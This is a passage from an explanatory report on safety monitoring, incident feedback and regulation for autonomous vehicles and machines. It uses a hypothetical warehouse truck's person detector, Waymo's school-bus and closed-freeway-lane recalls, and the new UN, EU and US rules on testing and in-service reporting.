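|---|---|---|
| The truck has at most one dangerous encounter per 100 hours | Protective stops for a person in its path, per 100 hours | More than 1.2 |
| The brakes achieve at least 1 metre per second squared on any permitted floor | Deceleration in each hard stop | Any value below 1 |
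| The camera rarely misses a person | Scanner stops for a person whom the camera missed | More than 1 in 10,000 dangerous encounters |
| The truck does not injure anyone | Injuries | Any |

Injuries are a lagging indicator, which records harm after it happens, while hard stops and weak brakes are leading indicators, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. Near misses are usually treated as leading indicators, but Ratiu and colleagues want lagging indicators to capture them too, because a near miss means the safety margin has already failed.

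UL 4600 doesn't allow makers to rely on lagging indicators alone, and the truck example shows why. A fleet of 1,000 trucks that fails exactly as often as the target allows has a 49% chance of going a month without a dangerous failure. If it fails three times as often, the chance is still about 12%. The same fleet has about 7,200 dangerous encounters a month. If 1% of these normally end with the truck stopped less than 20 centimetres from somebody, the fleet has about 17 such close stops a week. If the number doubles to 34, engineers can be fairly sure within a week that something has changed.

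Leading indicators can also mislead. If a new version of the detector misses kneeling workers, the truck no longer brakes for them, so hard stops decrease and the fleet looks safer. Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even though its indicator is within limits. They propose a second layer of indicators to check the first, such as an alarm whenever a loss occurs without earlier warning from the lower-level indicators. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai connect indicators to the risk assessment so that engineers can revise the estimated risk as measurements come in. Their example is an aircraft that taxis autonomously.

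### Recording an event

When an indicator crosses its threshold, or a worker reports a near miss, engineers need to find out which of the six links between camera and brakes failed. For that, the truck has to record:

- each camera image, with the times when the camera took it and the network received it
- every box from the detector with its confidence score, including boxes that later code discarded
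- the estimated distances and the decision to stop or continue
- the times when the safety controller received the stop command and passed it on
- speed, brake pressure, wheel slip and load
- the software version, the thresholds and the state of every runtime monitor
- data from a sensor that the detector doesn't use, such as the laser scanner

Suppose a near-miss record contains a box around the worker with a score of 0.4, and the code discards boxes that score below 0.5. The detector found the worker, so the makers should check the threshold before retraining. If the record left out discarded boxes, the event would look like a missed detection. Timestamps must come from synchronized clocks, since a difference of 0.2 seconds between the camera and the controller could make a late image look like a slow brake. The record also needs the software version, because a record from last month may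 describe a detector that is no longer in use. UL 4600 requires makers to link indicator data to the configuration that produced them.

The trucks can't keep every image, because 1,000 trucks running all day produce about 170 terabytes at 100 kilobytes per image. A common solution is to overwrite the recording continuously and save the last 30 seconds after a trigger such as a hard stop, a contact or a monitor's alarm. But none of these triggers fires if a truck passes ten centimetres from a kneeling worker without braking. The makers also need triggers outside the camera system, such as a button for workers to press, and should save some recordings at random.

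### Detecting drift without labels

Fleet data should also reveal drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 sources, distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes. New grey uniforms are an example of data drift. Concept drift is less of a problem for a person detector, because what counts as a person in an image doesn't change. But it could affect the decision to stop, for instance if the warehouse repaints its aisles and people behind a certain line no longer count as being in the truck's path.

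The obvious way to detect either kind is to check whether the detector makes more mistakes than before. This requires correct labels, which come late or never during operation. Hospitals eventually learn how their patients fared, but *Validation is not enough* lists delays ranging from hours for a transfer to intensive care to weeks for a confirmed diagnosis of sepsis. When the truck passes a worker it hasn't detected, no one reports the error.

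Engineers therefore fall back on signals that don't need labels, such as changes in the images or in the number of boxes per hour. Without labels, they can detect only changes in the inputs, according to work cited in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). The paper also cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test for drift gave a highly significant result, though none of the changes mattered in practice. Large samples can make even tiny changes statistically significant. If the truck's detector finds somebody in 10% of a million frames one week and in 10.1% the next, the difference is significant by a standard test, but the warehouse may just have been a little busier.

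The opposite error, missing a real decline, is more dangerous. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive results that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that work without true labels gave a reliable signal. A check against the true labels detected the decline soon after it began if the labels arrived immediately, but with the delays typical of mental-health outcomes, months to years, it never raised an alarm during the simulation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) similarly concludes that current methods across the field are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm.

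Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's confidence scores. If 1,000 boxes have an average score of 0.9, about 900 should be correct. This works only while the scores match the model's actual accuracy, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the method typically overestimates performance under concept drift. It has a worse defect for the truck, because it can't account for missed workers, who have no box and therefore no score. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead uses disagreement between models to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. This method's statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs.

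A breast cancer screening trial shows how a simple signal can help monitor an AI system. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe running Google's mammography system at 12 sites in London without letting it influence any decisions. They had set its threshold using images mostly from 2016, but the trial began in late 2023. In the earlier part of the study, they had waited up to 39 months to learn which women had cancer. For the trial, they instead used the recall rate, the share of women whom the system would call back for further tests, and compared it with the first human reader's rate.

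After about two weeks, the system's recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human readers. The researchers wanted a gap of at most 2 percentage points, so they changed the thresholds. The system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, with human readers at 4.7% in both services. The first service met the goal, but the gap at the second was still 5.3 points. Newer X-ray machines probably contributed to the gap. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of patients differed.

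The recall rate revealed the drift because the drift produced too many alarms. If the system had begun to overlook cancers, a lower recall rate might have looked like an improvement, just as fewer hard stops would on the truck. Human readers were also examining the same women, so the researchers could tell a change in the system from a change in the patients. The truck's makers would need a similar comparison, and the laser scanner could provide it.

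### When the detector is confidently wrong

The worst errors may not trigger any alarm, which is the main objection to all this monitoring. A detector that wrongly reports an empty aisle with high confidence gives the same output as one that reports it correctly. When Yatbaz and colleagues used the detector's highest confidence score as a warning signal, it did worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects that are easy to find. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitors built on a model's own features or uncertainty have a flaw that more data or a larger model won't fix. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may classify an aeroplane as a cat with high confidence, because it has learned only what separates cats from dogs.

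The objection is correct for monitors that depend on the detector itself, so the makers need information from another source. An independent sensor is the only source that can help at the moment of danger. If the scanner registers an object and the camera detects nobody, the truck can slow down at once and save the images. Most of these objects will be boxes and pallets, but some will be workers the camera missed. Yatbaz and colleagues caution that extra sensors just for monitoring aren't always worth their cost. On the truck, the scanner would also serve as a safeguard, which makes its cost easier to justify, although the scanner has blind spots too.

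Workers can report events that no sensor registered, but they will report only some of them. A worker kneeling with their back to the aisle, for example, may never notice how close a truck came. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* predicts that reports of harm will be insufficient for monitoring AI that clears X-rays without a radiologist, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. It proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

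For the truck, reviewers could watch random clips in which the detector found nobody. If one clip in 1,000 contains a missed worker, 3,000 clips give a 95% chance of including at least one, and at 20 seconds per clip the review takes about 17 hours. For a rarer blind spot, with one missed worker in 100,000 clips, the same chance would require about 1,700 hours. Reviewers can find misses in less time by drawing most of the clips from moments when the scanner registered something and the camera didn't, with a smaller random sample from the rest in case both sensors missed the same person.

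## Incident feedback: from event to changed system

When a reviewer or a worker finds that the camera missed somebody, the makers still have to use that case to make the truck safer. Incident feedback is the use of reported accidents, near misses and violations to change the tests, the system or its permitted conditions of use. TR 5469 recommends it but doesn't set out the steps, so the sequence below is one sensible way to do it, using the example of the truck that stopped about ten centimetres from a kneeling worker. Two of Waymo's recalls then show how the process can go when the same kind of event keeps happening after a fix.

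### Noticing the near miss and limiting the harm

The makers might learn of the near miss when the worker presses a button to report it, or from the recording the truck saves after every hard stop. If the 1,000 trucks between them stop this close to a kneeling worker twice a day, about 14 more near misses will happen while a report sits in a manager's inbox for a week.

Engineers then judge how serious the event was. They shouldn't rely on the outcome, because it depended a lot on luck. Suppose the truck was travelling at its full speed of 2 metres per second when the worker came into view 4 metres ahead. It should have stopped within 2 metres but took 3.9 because the detector was late. If the worker had come into view 3 metres ahead, the same delay would have caused the truck to hit them at 1.9 metres per second. On an oily floor, the truck would have hit them at 1.3 metres per second even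 if they had come into view 4 metres ahead. The makers should treat the event as a failure of the safety function, even though the truck stopped in time.

The makers don't know the cause yet, so for now they limit the trucks' speed. At 1 metre per second, a truck with the same late detection stops within 1.7 metres on a dry floor and 1.95 metres on an oily one. The limit should at first apply beyond the two racks where the near miss happened, then shrink as engineers rule out causes. Limiting speed only between racks would disrupt customers' work least, but the racks may not have contributed. If the worker's posture was the cause, the same thing can happen at the packing tables. The makers should also write down in advance what evidence they will need to lift the limit, because customers will soon ask.

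### Reconstructing the event

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gave a useful list of what a reconstruction needs in a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For violations without a reportable crash, NHTSA asked for video from at least 30 seconds before the event to 30 seconds after it, lined up with renderings of the car's planned path, its predictions of where others would go, and everyone's speed. It also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and what any remote helper had done.

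The recording shows why the truck used 1.9 metres more than it needed to stop. At full speed, it covers that distance in 19 camera frames. In the first 12 of those frames, the detector put no box around the worker. In the next seven it did, but the boxes scored below 0.5, so the code discarded them. The images arrived on time and the brakes worked normally. So two of the six links contributed, the detector and the code that discards low-scoring boxes. If the code had kept those boxes, the truck would have stopped 80 centimetres from the worker instead of 10.

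The engineers also want to know what a modified truck would have done. Replaying the recording through a new detector is only an open-loop test, so they have to rebuild the event in a simulator for a closed-loop test.

The copy may be inaccurate. When Fremont and colleagues re-simulated their track runs, the average error was about a metre, and an error that size could turn the truck's near miss into a comfortable stop or a collision. The result may also depend on the choice of simulator, as it did for Gao and colleagues.

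The engineers should therefore run the old software in the rebuilt aisle before they draw conclusions from it. The simulated truck should detect the worker about 19 frames late and stop about 10 centimetres away, as the real truck did. If it stops a metre away, the simulation is missing something that affected the real event.

### Finding the cause and widening the event

With a faithful copy of the incident, the engineers can change one thing at a time. When the worker stands in the same spot, the detector finds them at once. It still misses the kneeling worker under brighter lights and at the packing tables. This points to posture as the cause, and the training images confirm it, since none of them shows anyone kneeling.

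The data contained no kneeling people because the hazard analysis left out that posture. Engineers who trace the problem back to the analysis will ask which other postures it left out, such as sitting, lying, or bending into a crate, instead of only adding kneeling people to the data.

The answer determines how far the makers widen the event into a family of scenarios. The functional scenario becomes "a person well below standing height is in the truck's path". If they choose five postures, four facing directions, four kinds of clothing and four degrees of concealment, they get 320 combinations. Testing each combination with 20 random choices of distance, lighting and floor takes 6,400 runs, or about 18 hours on one computer at ten seconds per run.

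No formula gives the right width for a family of scenes. If the family contains only kneeling workers in blue jackets, a truck that hits someone in a grey jacket would still pass. A very wide family takes more testing and may contain so many harmless scenes that the average result hides failures in the dangerous ones. Before anyone starts on the fix, the makers should also set aside part of the family, for reasons explained below.

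### Fixing the truck without breaking it

The makers can retrain the detector with images of people in low postures, accept boxes with lower scores and put up with more unnecessary stops, or keep the speed limit permanently. They can also add a laser scanner that stops the truck for any obstacle. Retraining helps with the postures that somebody thought of, while the speed limit and the scanner also help with some others. The scanner can still miss an arm above its beam.

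A new detector has to go through regression tests, which repeat the earlier tests to check that nothing that worked has broken. The total number of failures is not enough to judge the result. Suppose the old detector failed 100 of 50,000 stored scenarios and the new one fails 90. The new one may have fixed 10 and broken none, or fixed 40 and broken 30. The makers need to compare the two versions scenario by scenario and examine each new failure, because it may be more common in real warehouses than the ones they fixed.

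Then they release the new version in stages, such as to 10 trucks, then 100, then all 1,000, and keep the old version ready in case they need to go back. Early stages can catch an obvious new fault, such as a truck that stops every minute, but they provide almost no evidence about the original problem. At the old rate of two near misses a day in 1,000 trucks, ten trucks would average 0.14 in a week even if the fix did nothing. A hundred trucks would average 2.8 in two weeks, so having none in that time would be fairly good evidence that the fix had some effect. The whole fleet would have to run for 15 days without a near miss of this kind to show with 95% confidence that the fix removed at least 90% of them.

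This check fails if the temporary speed limit is still in force, because slower trucks have fewer near misses however well the detector works. The makers can instead measure something the limit hardly affects, such as the number of frames between a kneeling worker coming into view and the first accepted box. They can also collect this data much faster, because the trucks pass many more kneeling workers than they nearly hit.

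### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator NHTSA, explains why the company's cars sometimes didn't. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that was waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so this was a regression.

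The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then passed it with the stop arm still out. Waymo detected this through field monitoring and later identified it as the first known event. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta event from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes earlier similar incidents as likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

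In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the fleet received it in steps between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall of this kind doesn't involve bringing them to a garage. The company reported 12 citations linked to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

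The violations continued, and by 1 December school police in Austin, Texas, had cited Waymo 20 times, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* (2025). In the latest case, the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute before the car passed it. At least eight of the 20 citations are not among the 12 that Waymo linked to the defect, and the recall report gives no cause for them. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children get on and off buses, but the company refused, saying its update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes another violation on 19 December, by which time Austin's bus cameras had recorded at least 22 that school year, seven of them with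 children visible. Waymo and the district also jointly collected data on the buses' light patterns.

A later case had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

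In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether the fix was adequate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

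A recall query isn't a finding, and NHTSA's statement that most of the violations it counted came after the software fix is hard to interpret. The total number of violations isn't public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The time periods are also unequal, with 56 days from the first known event to the end of the rollout and 134 from then to the end of March. If violations had continued at a constant rate until March, about 70% of them would have come after the fix, so a bare majority could be consistent with a falling rate. The fleet may also have encountered more buses per day in the later period. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would settle whether the rate fell. The majority does show that the November 2025 update didn't end the violations.

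Waymo's record since March is better evidence that something eventually worked. It has weaknesses too, since the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. Public information also doesn't show which of the later changes was responsible.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The other case began in April 2026, and Waymo filed two recalls over it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) documents the first. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the counts from the recall documents for the second, number 26E086.

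| Date in 2026 | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo's safety committee starts meeting on 20 April and restricts freeway driving until it has mitigations in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving on 19 May and decides on a recall on 8 June |
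| June | | Waymo updates the 3,871 recalled cars between 16 and 29 June and starts returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events | |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane events | California bans driverless Waymo cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then leaves freeways nationwide |
| 19 November | | Waymo recalls 4,488 cars, with no final remedy yet |

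The 13 events in spring are a minimum, because Waymo wrote that it had considered "these and other events". Five happened on one day in April and seven on one day in May. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well get it right, but cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the mistake until somebody closes the road to them. For testing, seven such events may therefore amount to little more than one scenario, much as 200 images of one kneeling worker do.

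Waymo attributed the May events to putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. The June update addressed both by improving the recognition of construction zones, giving them a higher priority, and slowing the car when it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles there. Outside the car, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance possible.

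The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two incidents when it banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, and on 6 November a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic (dates from The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions taken in response to the May events. The ban stays until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective actions.

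Waymo said the closed-lane events of October and November involved no injuries or collisions. It described the circumstances as unusual and continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, while its cars still drove on ordinary streets. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* notes that a separate recall on the same day, concerning officers who direct traffic by hand, did follow a collision. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November. These events are consistent with the company's low overall crash rate, since a good average can hide a recurring fault.

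### Where the loops could have failed

Neither recall report describes Waymo's tests. In the school-bus report, the company mentions only "successful validation" of the fix. We can't tell from the later violations whether those tests were good. They may not have represented the situations in which cars later broke the law, or they may have been sound and shown a low but nonzero failure rate that Waymo accepted. The trouble may also have come from outside the software, as with the remote assistant's answer. The public dates and causes do narrow down some of the other possibilities.

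Neither case shows an obvious delay in detection. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known school-bus event on the day it happened, or soon enough for engineers to find the cause in October. The fix took longer. Every car had the new software 56 days after that event, and all 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect date from this period. The recall report mentions no restriction on driving near school buses in the meantime. Pausing the cars during school hours would have prevented these violations at those times, whatever their cause. Waymo could answer that human drivers, who also pass stopped buses, would have made many of the same trips. That argument depends on how often each kind of driver does it, and Waymo hasn't published enough to check.

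The freeway restrictions look like a weak point. Waymo's April restriction did not keep seven cars out of closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. It may have covered too few roads, or Waymo may have lifted it when its mitigations were ready. The report doesn't give the area or the end date. After the incidents of 5 and 6 November, any limits in force were also too narrow to prevent three more events on 9 November.

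Waymo's flooded-road recall shows that acting quickly isn't enough. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo added restrictions the same day and began a recall of 3,791 cars four days later, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

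A fix can also be too specific to the known events. The school-bus update stopped the software from giving priority to getting out of a bus's way, but it couldn't help when a person told the car that the bus had no active signals. The June freeway update improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. On 6 November, as far as the news reports show, the highway patrol was slowing traffic on an open road. The published accounts don't say what the software detected that day, or whether the eleven autumn events had the same cause as those in spring, so they don't establish whether the fix was too narrow. The second recall includes Waymo's newer sixth-generation system, which the first did not, and the reported counts don't separate the two systems.

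Checking that the fix works may be the hardest part. Fourteen weeks passed between the return to freeways on 25 June and the first event in the November recall. If there really were no events in that time, a review at the end of September would have found a clean record. To judge how strongly that record suggested the fix was working, Waymo would have needed to count the closed lanes its cars had met and handled correctly, because a list of incidents would look the same whether there had been few closures that summer or many.

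Waymo judged its cars against human drivers, while the Austin district wanted no violations. A car that illegally passes one bus in 1,000 might meet the company's standard and fail the district's. The truck's makers can avoid this argument, or at least have it earlier, by agreeing on a pass mark with the warehouse before they start on the fix.

### Tests that stop being independent

Every incident that becomes a test makes the test set more relevant but less independent. Suppose the makers retrain the detector 20 times, and each version has a true failure rate of 10% on low-posture scenarios. They test every version on the same 100 scenarios and keep the best. If the versions' results are statistically independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one version fails five or fewer. The makers would think they had halved the failure rate when they had only picked a lucky version. If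 they also study each failed scenario and add similar images to the training data, the score will improve further without showing much about scenarios outside the set.

Setting aside part of the scenario family before the fix lets the makers test the final version on scenarios they didn't use to develop it. If a separate team holds back 300 scenarios and the final version passes all of them, the makers have 95% confidence that it fails fewer than 1% of scenarios of that kind. They can use each set this way only once, because if the truck fails and the engineers look at why, those 300 become part of the development set and the next version needs new ones.

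Held-back tests also have the same blind spots as the family they came from. A random selection of kneeling and sitting workers won't reveal that the detector misses people on ladders. Holding back a whole posture, or all the images from one warehouse, helps show the makers how well the fix carries over to something the engineers didn't tune it for. But the test still covers only postures that somebody listed, while real events after the release don't have this limitation. The closed-lane events of autumn were an independent test of the June update in this sense, although they took place on live freeways.

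### Learning at other people's expense

A manufacturer that waits for accidents before improving its machines learns from harm to the people near them. Most of these people, such as warehouse workers, road crews and schoolchildren, haven't agreed to that risk.

The usual reply is to learn from near misses, which are more common than injuries and do much less harm. Waymo's cases partly support this. The company found the cause of the first school-bus defect from events without a collision, and the freeway recalls also came before any reported injury in a closed lane. But near misses give a biased picture of the danger, because a truck that never detects a person makes no hard stop to record. Near-miss records will therefore contain many late detections and few complete detection failures, which are worse. Examples of those failures have to come from the scanner and the random clips described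 in the previous section.

Staged deployment limits the harm in a different way, by reducing the number of people injured while engineers find and fix a fault. Suppose a new version has a fault that injures somebody once in 10,000 truck-days, and engineers need 30 days after the first injury to find and fix it. They should expect three more injuries in those 30 days with 1,000 trucks in service, and 0.3 with 100 trucks. Staging doesn't prevent the first injury, which still happens after 10,000 truck-days on average, but that takes 100 days with the smaller fleet instead of ten. An immediate restriction on a large fleet can also prevent the later injuries, provided that it is broad enough to cover the next event as well as the last one.

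## Rules that require testing and feedback together

Waymo chose its own tests for the school-bus and freeway fixes, and no federal authority had to approve them before the cars returned to service. New international rules require outside review of such decisions, at least in countries that approve vehicles before sale. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body that writes technical rules for vehicles, adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

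The forum adopted the rules in two versions because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty, under which an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle and the other members normally accept that approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) has largely the same content but comes under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States and China. Each country has to turn GTR 26 into national law. According to the Council of the EU, a UN Regulation needs only a qualified majority to be adopted, while a global technical regulation needs consensus.

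### What makers have to show before release

The system has to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" and be free from unreasonable risk. Manufacturers support that claim with a safety management system, test results and a safety case.

A safety management system is the set of procedures by which a company finds hazards, tests its product, controls changes and responds to reports. Auditors check it throughout the product's life cycle. If the warehouse truck came under these rules, an auditor would ask who adds missing postures to the hazard analysis and who can impose a speed limit after a near miss. The tests, rather than the audit, check whether the detector finds kneeling workers.

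Makers have to test in simulation, on a track and in real traffic, and to show that each test environment is credible. The draft that the US regulator NHTSA published in January 2026 covered simulation in great detail. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and developers of self-driving cars, objected that some provisions covered the qualifications of individual staff who work with the simulator. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a June proposal to make manufacturers document the scope and limits of every simulation toolchain, the set of programs that produce a virtual test. The truck's makers would have to tell an assessor, for example, that their camera model leaves out dirt on the lens.

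The safety case brings this evidence together for each automated driving feature. Makers must maintain both the safety case and the management system. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, considers this significant because software updates and new operating areas can invalidate an old safety argument.

At the forum's March 2026 session, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

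### What they have to report and record

According to Consumer Reports, the draft has three tiers of reporting after release. Makers give prompt notice of critical occurrences, file short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodically report wider trends.

Under the January draft, an event could become reportable if somebody needed medical attention or a vehicle had to be towed. The carmakers' alliance considers both thresholds too low, because somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured and a car full of sensors may need a tow after a minor knock. These are fair points about paperwork, but the thresholds also miss dangerous events in which nobody is hurt and nothing is towed, such as when the truck stopped ten centimetres from the kneeling worker or when Waymo's cars drove past school buses.

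Such events can still be reported as performance issues that present an unreasonable risk to safety. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes these as deviations, degradations or limitations that affect the system's ability to drive within its declared operational design domain. If cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses after a software release, that would probably qualify, but a single violation might not, so the manufacturer's own monitoring has to find the pattern first.

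*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes using that monitoring as an early warning that a system is not responding in service as it should, given that it passed its assessment. On the truck, the safety performance indicators would provide this warning.

To find measurements that could serve as such warnings, the European Commission tested several on American driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Because crashes are so rare, an alarm with this accuracy would still go off mostly in normal driving, so these measurements are better for tracking trends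 across a fleet than for judging single events.

Cars also need a data storage system so investigators can see what happened. In May 2026 the drafting group proposed that GTR 26 require images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Delegates adopted a revised version that month. Fourteen seconds would easily cover the truck's near miss, but not the Austin case in which a school bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute. NHTSA asked Waymo for at least 30 seconds on either side of each violation.

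Neither text has a settled procedure for turning a report into a test, and TR 5469 leaves out this step too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* listed guidance on developing scenarios from in-service reports as still in progress. In September 2026, delegates set up a task force on exchanging information relevant to scenarios. If it succeeds, a company could run a simulated test based on a flooded road that another company's cars encountered, before its own cars meet a flood.

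### Approval, and when the rules take effect

The approval authority can examine the safety management records, evaluate the safety case and run its own confirmatory tests. As under other UN Regulations, it can withdraw an approval if the vehicles no longer conform.

Regulation No. 185 will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the regulation on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted, and enters into force, six months after that notice unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the June vote.

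GTR 26 has no such date because it binds nobody directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 treaty is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text into its own rules, and to give written reasons if it finds it can't. China told delegates in January that its national regulation would follow the draft but add more detailed provisions.

The forum is also still working out how to apply the texts. A guidance document meant to explain the duties without adding new ones may come to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In a September 2026 paper, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Two authorities could therefore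 reasonably check different things before approving the same car.

### The European Union's check on simulators

The EU has had binding rules that require both testing and feedback since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it on 3 March 2026. In the regulation's recitals, the Commission explains that authorities need criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains. Manufacturers must also report data from vehicles in use to the authorities that approved them.

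The 2022 text has assessors judge a virtual toolchain by its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. TR 5469 uses the same attributes for simulator credibility, except usability, which concerns the training and experience that people need to run the simulator properly. The carmakers' alliance considers a similar requirement in the UN draft excessive, but there is a good reason to assess usability. A correct braking model gives a wrong stopping distance if somebody enters the friction of a dry floor when the floor is oily, and comparing the model with real brakes won't reveal that mistake.

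The EU text also comes closer than the UN rules to setting a numerical safety criterion. The 2022 version gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for bringing a system to market, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the zero-failure rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show this, far more than it can drive before release. The evidence that a system meets the criterion is therefore only as reliable as the simulation used to produce it, which explains why the regulation covers simulation toolchains in such detail.

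### Self-certification and crash reports in the United States

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the vehicles turn out to be unsafe. Those standards include no test for automated driving. NHTSA's main source of feedback is its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which took effect in June 2025. The order requires listed manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged at the time or within the 30 seconds before. They must report the most serious crashes, such as those in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, within five days, and less serious ones in monthly reports.

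An order that requires companies to report only crashes doesn't cover violations that cause no crash, so NHTSA learned of the Atlanta school-bus event from the media. Consumer Reports adds that a useful report would include whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether a system failed, and whether a remote helper was involved. It also wants the number of miles driven, because crash counts mean little without it.

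NHTSA has not yet adopted the UN rules as US regulations, but it is collecting ideas for changes. In its *Request for Comment on Vestigial Vehicle Safety Regulations* (2026), it looked for existing requirements that hold back new technology without serving safety, with comments due by 24 March. On 31 July it opened a docket on updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and monitoring after release. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. Because the guidance is voluntary, it would not require anyone to submit a safety case.

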